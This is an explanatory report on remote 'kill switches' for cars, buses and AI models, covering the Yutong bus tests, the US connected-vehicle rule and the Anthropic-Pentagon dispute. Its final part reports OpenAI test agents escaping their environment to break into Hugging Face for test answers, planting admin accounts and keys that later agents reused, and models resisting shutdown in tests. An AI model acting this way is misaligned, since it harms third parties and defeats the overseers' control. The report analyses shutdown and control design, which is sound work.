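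None of these reports establishes why the connection failed. It may have been an accident, such as a fault at the company that provides the satellite service. Someone may have interfered with the signal, though a single local jammer could hardly have reached both Moscow and Krasnodar, which are more than 1,000 km apart. Or someone may have cut the cars off on purpose. A representative of Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group, said this was possible but gave no evidence. The pattern of failures doesn't show which explanation is right, because the alarm stops the car when it loses contact, whatever the reason.

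Porsche said the alarm was a version made for Russia and was not the company's responsibility, according to heise online's *Porsche in Russia*. The company had stopped delivering cars to Russia in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Some owners got their cars to start by rebooting the alarm or disconnecting the battery for up to 10 hours, and Rolf's workshops reset or removed the alarm in others.

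Losing contact is poor evidence of theft, so a car alarm shouldn't respond to it as it would to a theft report. It could show a warning and let the car run for another week, or accept a code that only the owner knows. A thief could exploit the extra week by blocking the signal, which is presumably why the designers didn't include it. But an owner whose car depends on the maker's services needs a way to start it after the maker leaves the country.

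### Logs and compensation

A log in the vehicle would help settle several of these disputes. If Smith's device had recorded the time of each command and whether the engine was running, she and her lender could have checked her account against the log. A log in the Porsches that distinguished a lost connection from a stop command would have shown whether anyone had ordered the cars to stop, though not why a connection failed.

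Nevada requires makers of these devices to label each one with a unique identifier and keep records of it for its useful life, according to Counsel Stack's *Nevada § 598.9716*. That helps an investigator identify which device was in a car. Owners also need a log they can read without asking the company they are accusing. The device should sign each entry so neither side can alter it unnoticed.

Compensation gives a lender a reason to prevent errors, but only if borrowers get the money. CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC* reports a final award of $32.6 million for consumers, which also covers overcharging and wrongful repossessions, and a $10 million penalty. By then USASF was bankrupt and had stopped operating, so its borrowers may never receive the full amount. Consumer Federation of America (2025) warned that the bureau might dismantle much of its supervision of car lenders, which had uncovered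 misuse of the devices. If it does, borrowers may have to rely more on their own claims.

A lender could compensate borrowers much sooner by taking a fixed sum off the loan whenever it wrongly disables a car. If that sum were the $500 the court accepted, Bolender would have received more than the $389 her lender demanded that morning. If the lender later went bankrupt, the borrower would already have the reduction and wouldn't have to wait with the other creditors.

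## Assessing the risk from governments and foreign suppliers

A borrower can sue a lender who wrongly disables a car, but a city has little hope of compensation if the maker of its buses shuts them down on a foreign government's orders. Most defences against hijackers don't help either. A bus that checks the signatures on commands will accept the maker's shutdown command, because the maker holds the signing key.

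The worry that a state could force a supplier to stop vehicles combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Question | Evidence that would help answer it |
| --- | --- |
| Does the supplier have remote access? | A test of the vehicle and its modem |
| Does the access reach something the vehicle needs in order to run? | A trace of the path from the modem to the battery, motor and brakes |
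| Could a state compel the supplier to use it? | The supplier's ownership and the laws of its home country |
| What would the state gain? | The number of vehicles that would stop, and what depends on them |
| What would the state lose? | The supplier's foreign sales, and likely retaliation |

If the supplier has no access, the buyer can ignore the other four questions. A supplier's promise to obey local law doesn't show whether it has access. Even if access is proven, it doesn't follow that any government would want to use it.

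### Two buses inside a mountain

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signals could reach them. One was a new Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the company wanted to know whether the buses could be used for surveillance and whether a supplier's digital access could affect them.

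The surveillance result was reassuring, because the cameras have no internet connection and can't send pictures out of the bus. The VDL can't receive software updates over the air, but the Yutong can, and its maker has direct access to each bus for updates and diagnostics. That access runs through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card and reaches the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that "in theory" the manufacturer could stop the bus or make it unusable.

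The words "in theory" matter because Ruter found a route from the maker to a system the bus can't run without, but did not report finding a hidden stop function or any case of someone using the route to stop a bus. The Associated Press article *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) went further, opening with the claim that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off. It also notes that nobody can drive the buses remotely.

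Yutong told The Guardian that it "strictly complies" with local laws, stores the buses' data encrypted in Germany, and uses the data only for maintenance and improvement. Those assurances do not address whether it could stop a bus, but its other replies do. EVMagz reports that operators can use some remote functions, such as warming the interior before service, but that Yutong says it has no access to those systems. The company has also called remote intervention technically impossible, and says that updates have no physical connection to propulsion and need the operator's approval.

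Yutong and Ruter may be describing different parts of the bus. An update channel could be separate from the motor controller and still reach the power supply, and a bus without power won't move. They could settle this with a further test in which Yutong supplies a harmless update meant to interrupt the power on a parked bus, and Ruter checks whether the bus accepts it without an operator's approval.

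Ruter also reported that experts had found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies use. The platform's provider has since dealt with the flaws. Even a city that fully trusted Yutong would have had reason to worry, since an outsider who broke into the platform might have reached the buses.

The Yutong bus is fairly easy to protect. Its systems are not closely integrated, and the critical functions have only one connection to the outside, so an operator can disconnect the bus without taking it apart. Ruter said it was developing firewalls to keep control local and delaying incoming signals so that its staff could inspect updates before they reached the bus. It also promised stricter security requirements in future purchases. It wants to act before the next generation of buses arrives, because their systems will be more integrated and harder to isolate.

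### What Denmark and Britain concluded

Movia, Denmark's largest public transport operator, has 469 Chinese-made electric buses, 262 of them made by Yutong. The City of Copenhagen's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Movia was reviewing the risk that someone could deactivate the buses remotely. The Danish civil protection agency had no record of any remote shutdown, according to Sustainable Bus's *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*.

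Movia told the Associated Press that the Norwegian findings showed neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. This may be consistent with Ruter's account, because taking control of a bus could mean steering and accelerating it, which requires much more than cutting its power.

In September 2026 Movia released an assessment by the consulting firm EY. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* reports that Movia said the assessment gave it no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others. Yutong's documents met every requirement in the software-update category. However, EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus. The assessment is therefore useful evidence about whether Yutong has proper procedures, but weak evidence about what Yutong could do if it decided, or was ordered,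 to ignore them. Movia plans to ask for clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and incident reports.

Accounts conflict on whether Britain had finished its inquiry by early January 2026. RSIS writes that Britain finished on 3 January and agreed with Ruter that disabling the buses remotely was technically possible. Five days later, a member of the House of Lords put a similar claim to the transport minister, Lord Hendy. He replied that his department and other parts of government were "still looking at this", according to Westminster Brief. The minister's statement is better evidence than the RSIS account and suggests that the inquiry was still open, though officials may already have reached a view on the technical question.

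The Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, gave the government's conclusion in a letter dated 22 May, which Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarises. England has just over 600 Yutong buses, about 2% of all its buses and 12% of its electric ones. Alexander considered the risk managed, partly because the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle types, had assessed how the buses receive software. Staff must install updates in a workshop or garage, not remotely.

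How much protection this offers depends on whether the modem lets a British Yutong accept remote updates. If it doesn't, the maker has no obvious way to send a harmful one. If it does, and the maker has merely agreed not to send any, the protection lasts only as long as the maker keeps to that agreement. The letter also mentions that Britain has adopted UN Regulations 155 and 156. These require manufacturers to organise defences against intruders and careless or dishonest staff, but they are less useful against a manufacturer whose own management is carrying out a government's order.

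Singapore has so far relied on manufacturers' assurances to its transport ministry that the city's existing electric buses can't receive remote commands. In January 2026 the ministry said independent technical assessments were under way. Singapore has since ordered 100 more electric buses from a Yutong consortium. Norway has not banned Chinese buses, but its transport ministry has proposed guidance for buyers that covers suppliers' security ties and the danger of depending too heavily on one supplier.

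### The price of having no remote updates

The VDL was safer than the Yutong on this point because its maker could not change its software remotely. That also makes repairs slower, because somebody would have to visit every bus to fix a software flaw, much as Jeep owners needed a USB drive or a dealer in 2015.

For buses, this drawback may be acceptable because most of them return to a depot at night. If an update took one technician an hour per bus (an invented figure), five technicians could update a fleet of 100 in less than three working days. A carmaker with a million customers can't do the same, because many owners will ignore a letter asking them to visit a dealer.

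Ruter compared a new bus with an older one, so its test doesn't show that Dutch buses are generally safer than Chinese ones. European makers are adding remote updates too, for example on the Mercedes eIntouro, according to Sustainable Bus. A buyer who avoids Yutong may therefore choose another maker with the same kind of access, although under a different government's laws.

### Whether a state would use the access

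BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that controls sensitive trade, argues in *Connected Vehicles* that Chinese and Russian companies "may be compelled to share data or allow remote access". China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 provides a fair legal basis for the claim about Chinese companies, because it requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The law doesn't mention disabling vehicles, but a company ordered to disable them during a war would have very little room to refuse.

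Governments other than China's also have power over their companies. Sanctions can force an American or European firm to stop serving customers abroad, and a car that depends on the firm's servers may then lose functions its owner paid for. Buyers should ask suppliers from friendly countries the same questions, even if they expect different answers about what those governments would gain.

Tranum and Hellström argue in a RUSI commentary that a state would lose too much by ordering a manufacturer to shut down its vehicles remotely. Foreign customers would then stop buying from that manufacturer, and probably from others in the same country. Yutong's accounts support this argument as it applies to the company. In 2025 it earned 21.11 billion yuan from buses abroad and 15.40 billion at home. Foreign customers therefore provided about 58% of its bus revenue, which would give its managers a strong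 commercial reason to resist such an order.

The Chinese government would lose little from Yutong's foreign sales alone, which at about $3 billion are less than a thousandth of China's exports. It would lose more if buyers stopped trusting everything else China sells with a modem in it, such as cars, phones and solar equipment. In peacetime that seems a very large loss to accept for stopping some buses, and the RUSI argument is convincing.

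The threat of lost trade is a weaker deterrent in wartime. Sanctions and blockades might already have ended most trade between the two sides, and a government that expected them to would have less to lose by acting first. Many Western carmakers left Russia within months of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so the prospect of losing future sales there could no longer deter them much. Customers in neutral countries would still notice a shutdown, but a government fighting a war it considers vital may accept years of lost exports for a few days' advantage.

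The advantage of a remote shutdown would depend on surprise. A threat would give Ruter time to disconnect its buses, and after a first attack other operators would disconnect theirs. A state would therefore probably save its remote access for the opening hours of a conflict, when stopped vehicles could delay troops, hospital staff and repair crews. Years without an incident are weak evidence against the risk of such an attack. The OECD's *European Governments Investigate Remote Control Risks in Chinese AI-Enabled Electric Buses* (2025) classes the bus case as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody has reported any harm.

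The gain also grows with the number of vehicles. Stopping 2% of England's buses would be a nuisance in most places, though a serious one in any city that had bought mainly Yutongs. Private cars could matter more. Chinese brands took 14.6% of European new-car sales in September 2026, according to Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*. If they kept that share for 15 years, roughly one car in seven on European roads would be theirs. A state would need several manufacturers to cooperate to stop all of these cars, but stopping far fewer could block a city's main roads.

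A buyer can compare the risk with the cost of avoiding it. Movia estimated in 2025 that choosing European electric buses over Chinese ones in future tenders would cost an extra 13 to 26 million kroner a year. If a mass shutdown would cause 500 million kroner of harm (an invented figure), avoiding Chinese buses would be worth the extra cost only if a shutdown would otherwise happen more often than about once in 38 years at the low estimate, or once in 19 years at the high one.

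That comparison is too generous to the European buses because it assumes they carry no such risk. It also assumes a shutdown would do the same harm on any day, but one in wartime could do much more. The comparison still shows why isolating the buses is attractive. If a firewall removed most of the risk for a small part of the price, few operators would need to pay for a different supplier.

### The US rule on connected vehicles

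The United States has chosen to exclude suppliers. BIS issued its connected-vehicle rule in January 2025, and companies had to comply from March 2026. For passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), the rule restricts external communication systems and self-driving software that have a sufficient link to China or Russia.

From the 2027 model year, companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction may not sell new vehicles containing these systems in the United States. Other manufacturers may not use connection or self-driving software from such companies. The ban on connection hardware starts with the 2030 model year, or on 1 January 2029 for parts that have no model year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban on Connected Vehicles Narrowed with General Authorizations*. New American cars from model years 2027 to 2029 may therefore still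 have a Chinese modem, but not new Chinese software to run it.

Manufacturers and importers do much of the enforcement themselves. They must investigate their supply chains and report to BIS in a Declaration of Conformity (DLA Piper, 2026). Software written before 17 March 2026 is exempt, provided that no company with Chinese or Russian links has changed it since (Honigman's *Navigating New BIS Regulations*). This condition makes some sense as a defence against remote stops, because a supplier that can't change the code can't add a stop to it later. It offers no protection against a function hidden in the code before that date.

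BIS warns that foreign adversaries could collect information about drivers and "remotely manipulate vehicles". Banning a supplier addresses the risk that a government could compel it to help, and has the real advantage that nobody has to test each car. Ruter needed a team of experts and a site inside a mountain to examine two buses, and a later update could have made its findings out of date.

But the rule takes little account of whether a car's modem can reach its motor, so it excludes a well-isolated Chinese system and allows a badly isolated one from elsewhere. The 2014 Jeep would have posed the same danger to its driver under this rule. The rule also leaves out vehicles already on the road and all trucks and buses, including the Yutong bus, the best-studied example of the danger. BIS said it intended to cover trucks and buses in a separate rule because their supply chains are more complex.

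The rule has affected Chinese-backed carmakers unevenly. Polestar, an electric-car brand whose largest backer is the Chinese group Geely, said in June that the government was forcing it to stop US sales from the 2027 model year (Revell, 2026, *Polestar banned from US market under rule targeting China-linked connected vehicles*). InsideEVs reports that Volvo, which Geely also controls, may keep selling. American companies need permission too, and Ford has asked to continue importing its Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV it builds in China (AsiaOne, 2026, *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses*).

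Congress may soon make the policy stricter and harder to reverse. In early December 2026, four lawmakers from both parties announced a deal on the Connected Vehicle Security Act. The latest House text adds Iran and North Korea to the list of countries and keeps the dates of 2027 for vehicles and software and 2030 for hardware (EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible*). Stumpf reports that the ban would last until at least 2042, that the Commerce Department could extend it five years at a time, and that the House expects to vote the following week under a procedure that needs a two-thirds majority. Neither chamber had passed the bill as of 4 December (IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, warned in July that an earlier version needed substantial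 changes (Li's *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*, 2026).

The ban's sponsors talk at least as much about trade as about security. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar calls Chinese-made vehicles "rolling data collection devices" and warns that they would undercut American manufacturers. Many supporters would want the ban for economic reasons alone, so their support is poor evidence of how likely a remote shutdown is, though the security worry could still be right.

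### The impaired-driving law

Americans also argue about a "kill switch" that their own government has ordered. The infrastructure law of November 2021 directs NHTSA to require technology in new passenger vehicles that detects impaired drivers. The technology may monitor how someone drives, measure whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above 0.08%, or both. It must work passively, without the driver blowing into a tube, and be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". The law cites an estimate that such technology could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year. NHTSA missed the November 2024 deadline for issuing the standard.

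Critics call this a kill switch because a car's software could stop it from being driven based on an automated assessment, and the driver would have nobody to appeal to. They also fear that police, insurers or hackers could access the monitoring. Representative Thomas Massie tried to block funding for the requirement in November 2023, but the House rejected his amendment by 229 votes to 201.

The law requires the car to detect impairment and respond. It doesn't require a radio link or give police or anyone else a remote command to stop the car, so the label is misleading in this respect. The closest comparison is a breath-test lock that detects impairment without a breath test, which can operate in a car with no modem.

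The critics have a stronger case about wrongful stops. Suppose the technology wrongly blocks one sober trip in 100,000, and 100 million cars each make three trips a day (the figures are invented). A typical driver would be wrongly blocked about once in 90 years, but 3,000 people a day would be unable to drive. Some would be on their way to a hospital or fleeing a wildfire. NHTSA could reduce the harm by having the technology limit a car's speed instead of blocking the trip, or by allowing an emergency override, though drunk drivers would try to use the override too.

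Whether their worry about hackers is justified depends on the design. A detector that shares a network with the modem might give an intruder, or the maker, another way to keep a car from starting. NHTSA could prevent most of this by requiring the detector to make its decision inside the car and ignore messages from outside. The law neither requires nor forbids that, so NHTSA would have to include the requirement in its standard.

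### Governments disabling their own citizens' cars

There appears to be no documented case of a government remotely disabling private cars against their owners' wishes. Police direct OnStar's slowdowns, but only after the owner has reported the car stolen. A dealer reportedly locked the tractors from Melitopol. Kadyrov blamed Tesla without offering proof, and nobody has established why the Porsches in Russia stopped.

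In a country with a free press, the lack of reported cases is reasonably good evidence that governments haven't remotely disabled cars on a large scale. American borrowers whose lenders disabled their cars told newspapers and legislatures about it, and people stranded by their own government would probably do the same. A few secret uses against individual suspects would be much harder to detect. Governments also have simpler ways to stop a driver, such as suspending a licence or seizing the car.

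China is building more of the technical means for remote control. Kong (2026) reports in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* that a national safety standard will require new cars with driver assistance to monitor safety continuously, record data and allow remote management. Remote management could mean little more than sending software fixes, or it could include switching off functions while someone is using the car. Even the milder version would connect every such car to its maker, and the Chinese government can pressure a maker at home more easily than it can reach a bus in Oslo.

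## Fitting a stop to an AI model

Who can stop an AI model depends mostly on whose computers it runs on. If the supplier runs the model, customers need a network connection to use it, and the supplier can cut that connection at any moment. A bus operator that distrusts the manufacturer can disconnect its buses from the network and keep driving them, but a company that distrusts its AI supplier can disconnect and keep using the model only if it has its own copy.

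### Whose computers the model runs on

A hosted model is the easiest kind to stop because its provider can shut it down for everyone, close one customer's account or block particular requests. The commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has safeguards that check for harmful use in real time and sometimes intervene, according to a 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*).

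Safeguards like these sometimes block legitimate users. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the general commercial version. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a more urgent case. The company, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models, was investigating a break-in and asked hosted models to analyse the attacker's commands. The providers' filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

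The Pentagon gets a special version of Claude through other companies' platforms, and once a copy is in use there, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut it down. A monitoring tool gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. The Pentagon can switch the model off, and so, presumably, can the company that runs the machines for it. A customer worried about a remote stop should question both that company and the AI developer.

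A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to stop it, since taking down the download page doesn't affect the copies people already have. Stopping each of those copies requires finding whoever runs it. Rep. Ted Lieu co-wrote a bill that would make AI companies keep the ability to shut down their models. It leaves out downloadable models, which he calls "a difficult problem" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

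That independence is useful to network defenders. After the hosted models refused, Hugging Face did its analysis with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines, where no provider could interrupt the work. It now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need one.

An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a company's email system. It may hold accounts with a dozen other companies. Each of these companies can close the agent's account with them, but none can halt the model. The agent's provider can halt the model, but may not know what the agent has left behind on the other companies' systems.

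### What keeps running

People who talk about shutting down an AI system may mean any of four actions, and each of them leaves something running.

| Action | What it ends | What it leaves running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the computation | The model's work on those machines | Copies elsewhere, and any programs the agent has started on other systems |
| Cut off a user | That account's use of the model | The model, its other users, and the user's access to rival models |
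| Withdraw an agent's passwords and permissions | Its access to those services | The agent itself, and any access nobody knows about |
| Return to an earlier version | Faults that only the newer version has | Older faults, and copies of the newer version elsewhere |

TJ Marlin, who heads the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, says in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that a stop "has to reach what the agent can do and touch", because halting an agent that has already broken into a network doesn't undo the break-in. If an agent has access to a company's bank account, withdrawing that access may matter more than halting the model, and it's less disruptive if thousands of other customers use the same model.

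A sudden halt can also do damage. If someone halts an agent while it is moving customer records to a new database, some records may end up in both databases and others in neither. The designer can limit the damage by having the agent save its progress after each step, so that a person can finish the work or undo it.

Returning to an earlier version is often the least disruptive choice for a hosted service, because customers still have a working model. But the provider has to keep the old version ready to run and know when the fault first appeared, since returning to a version that already has the fault doesn't help. Customers with their own copies have to switch versions themselves.

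In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a stop shouldn't rely on the model's cooperation. It belongs in the machines that run the model and in the accounts the model uses, behind permissions the model doesn't have.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents that OpenAI was testing had carried out the break-in that Hugging Face was investigating. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack computer systems, so it had turned off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have. The agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of the dates.

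| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the test, but the on-call team advises that they needn't stop it |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal server offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, without knowing who was behind it |
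| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI, which investigates and soon stops the active tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI removes 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, cuts the research environment's outbound network access and connects the activity with Hugging Face |
| By 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work using the family of research models, and OpenAI locks the weights |
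| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved, and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

On 27 June OpenAI could have stopped the test but chose not to, so the stop failed because nobody ordered it. OpenAI had detected the activity more than three weeks before it halted the tests for good, and its staff had traced it to the right test, but they misjudged how serious it was. Marlin calls detection "the real bottleneck" for AI shutdowns, but in this case the delay came after detection. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

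It might have helped if the test had paused automatically after the alert and restarted only when a senior person agreed. Pausing an internal test wastes some computing time and delays some research, so a company can accept many false alarms for each break-in it prevents. The same rule would be much more disruptive for a model that millions of customers were using.

The action on 5 July was too narrow. It removed a server and some passwords, and OpenAI let the tests resume after closing the weaknesses it knew about. The agents found another way out a day later. The same models were running, with the same reason to look for the answers, so they could still exploit any flaw OpenAI had missed.

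Hugging Face ended the break-in to its systems before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. It revoked the stolen credentials, closed the flaws the agents had used and rebuilt the affected machines. It had no way to halt the agents themselves and didn't know which model they ran on. When an agent acts through other companies' systems, those companies may have to stop it before its developer does, and they need to be able to do so without knowing whose agent it is.

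They also need to be quick. Hugging Face's log of the attack has more than 17,000 events. That is about four a minute if they were spread evenly over the three days, so an hour's delay would have allowed about 240 more. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day, including weekends, when this attack took place.

Halting the first agents would not have made OpenAI's network safe. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. Besides halting the agents, OpenAI had to find and remove everything they had left behind, and it rebuilt a large part of the affected research system.

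It also had trouble finding every copy. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the main research model, and the next day it shut down another version from the same family that was still in light use. This was ten days after the alert, and all of these copies were inside one company that wanted to stop them. A company can't be sure of a complete shutdown unless it keeps an up-to-date list of every copy and where each one runs.

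An earlier version of the model might not have been much safer. The research model had trained during weeks when agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet in ways OpenAI hadn't intended, and cheating became more common over those training runs. To get rid of habits learned then, OpenAI would have had to go back to a version from before that period. Models derived from the research model might have inherited the same habits, so it was sensible to stop them as well.

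These stops caused relatively little disruption. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and the company says the incident didn't affect its products. A provider that halted its most popular model would cut off hospitals, banks and software companies within minutes, so the people deciding would probably hesitate longer.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade the Pentagon to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two, because it thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and existing law didn't address the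 surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*).

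The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude, or change how it behaved, during military operations. He was suspicious partly because an Anthropic executive had asked how a contractor was using Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that media reports linked the question to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

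Anthropic's main answer to an appeals court was that it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed and could not see how the Pentagon used them, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. A deployed copy doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't send it an update the way a carmaker can send one to a car. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before they replace the old one.

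Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation and the related orders on 26 March, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 27 August she issued a final ruling for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had retreated from the argument that Anthropic had secret access, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech.

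The challenge to the second designation, made under a 2018 law on supply chain security, went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

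The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. It didn't find that the company had a hidden switch. The 2018 law covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that a good motive is no defence. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed because she thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits in its contract. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

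Both rulings can stand because the appeals court said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the other, narrower law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

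Michael feared a remote stop during an operation, while the appeals court was more concerned about a future version that refuses a task. The evidence that Anthropic couldn't order a remote stop is strong, because the government didn't contest it. But the company trains a refusal into the model's weights, so it is present wherever the model runs and needs no remote command. The Pentagon can test a new version for refusals before installing it, but it can't test every order that someone might give in a war.

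Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a fair reason to buy from another company, which Lin's ruling allows, but a weaker reason to call the supplier a security risk, since a rival's model may refuse orders too. The Pentagon could reduce the danger with any supplier by getting the right to keep an approved version for as long as it wants, and by having a second company's model ready to take over.

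A customer can block a chatbot with one change to a firewall, but when other software depends on the model, somebody has to find each program and replace the model in it. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on 27 February, the day of Trump's order, and the Department of Homeland Security later told staff to block it with firewalls. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove it from its systems. In June, Michael said the move to other suppliers was about two-thirds complete, according to the government-technology site MeriTalk.

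The lack of a switch also has a drawback. Anthropic can't see whether the Pentagon respects its two restrictions and couldn't stop a violation if it heard of one, so the restrictions depend entirely on the contract. People who fear that a government will misuse AI might want the developer to have a remote stop for that reason. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act and of a similar British proposal also see such a stop as a safeguard, though mostly against runaway models. A commander in the middle of an operation would see the same switch as a way for a private company, or anyone who broke into it, to disarm part of the military. No design can give the developer a reliable stop and also assure the commander that nobody outside the military can use it.

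### Stops built into chips

A stop built into the chip could halt copies of a model that the model's developer can't reach, because even a downloaded model needs powerful chips to run at scale. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed building security features for this purpose into AI chips. One possibility is an expiring licence, which the owner would have to renew regularly to keep the chip working normally.

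If such a chip's licence ran out, it would stop whatever its owner was running, whether that was a rogue agent or a hospital's scan analysis. Millions of chips have already been sold without the feature, so for years anyone who wanted to avoid the stop could use older hardware.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, rejected the idea in August 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch or back door in a chip would help hackers and hostile states, because no one can ensure that only the right people use such a weakness. He compared it with the Clipper chip, a 1990s American plan for encryption hardware with built-in government access, in which researchers found flaws. He said phone owners can choose to turn on a feature that locks a lost phone, but they would not control a switch built into a chip.

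Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over possible back doors in the H20, a chip it designed for the Chinese market. A compulsory stop would have confirmed Chinese buyers' worries about American chips, which are similar to Ruter's worries about Chinese buses.

Supporters of chip security reply that checking where a chip is doesn't require the power to stop it. A server at a known place can send the chip a message and time the signed answer. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 km away. A smuggler can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip look further away. An intruder who broke this check might learn where some chips are, but couldn't use it to halt a data centre.

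That is a good answer for location, and in December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing optional software for tracking where chips are. But the answer doesn't address Reber's objection to a compulsory stop. If every chip of one generation obeyed the same command, a single stolen key or a flaw in the checking software could halt all of them. Threshold authorisation would make the key harder to steal or abuse, but it wouldn't help against a flaw that let an intruder bypass the check.

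The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have required advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before export, and exporters to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up in the wrong place or someone had tampered with it. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the House version, had earlier told Reuters that he also wanted to keep chips from starting if they lacked a proper export licence. The bill did not require this or any other stop, but it ordered a study of further security features, which could bring the idea back. A location rule would become a stop if it also kept a chip from running in the wrong place, or whenever the chip couldn't reach the server that checks its location.

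## Setting the legal power to order a stop

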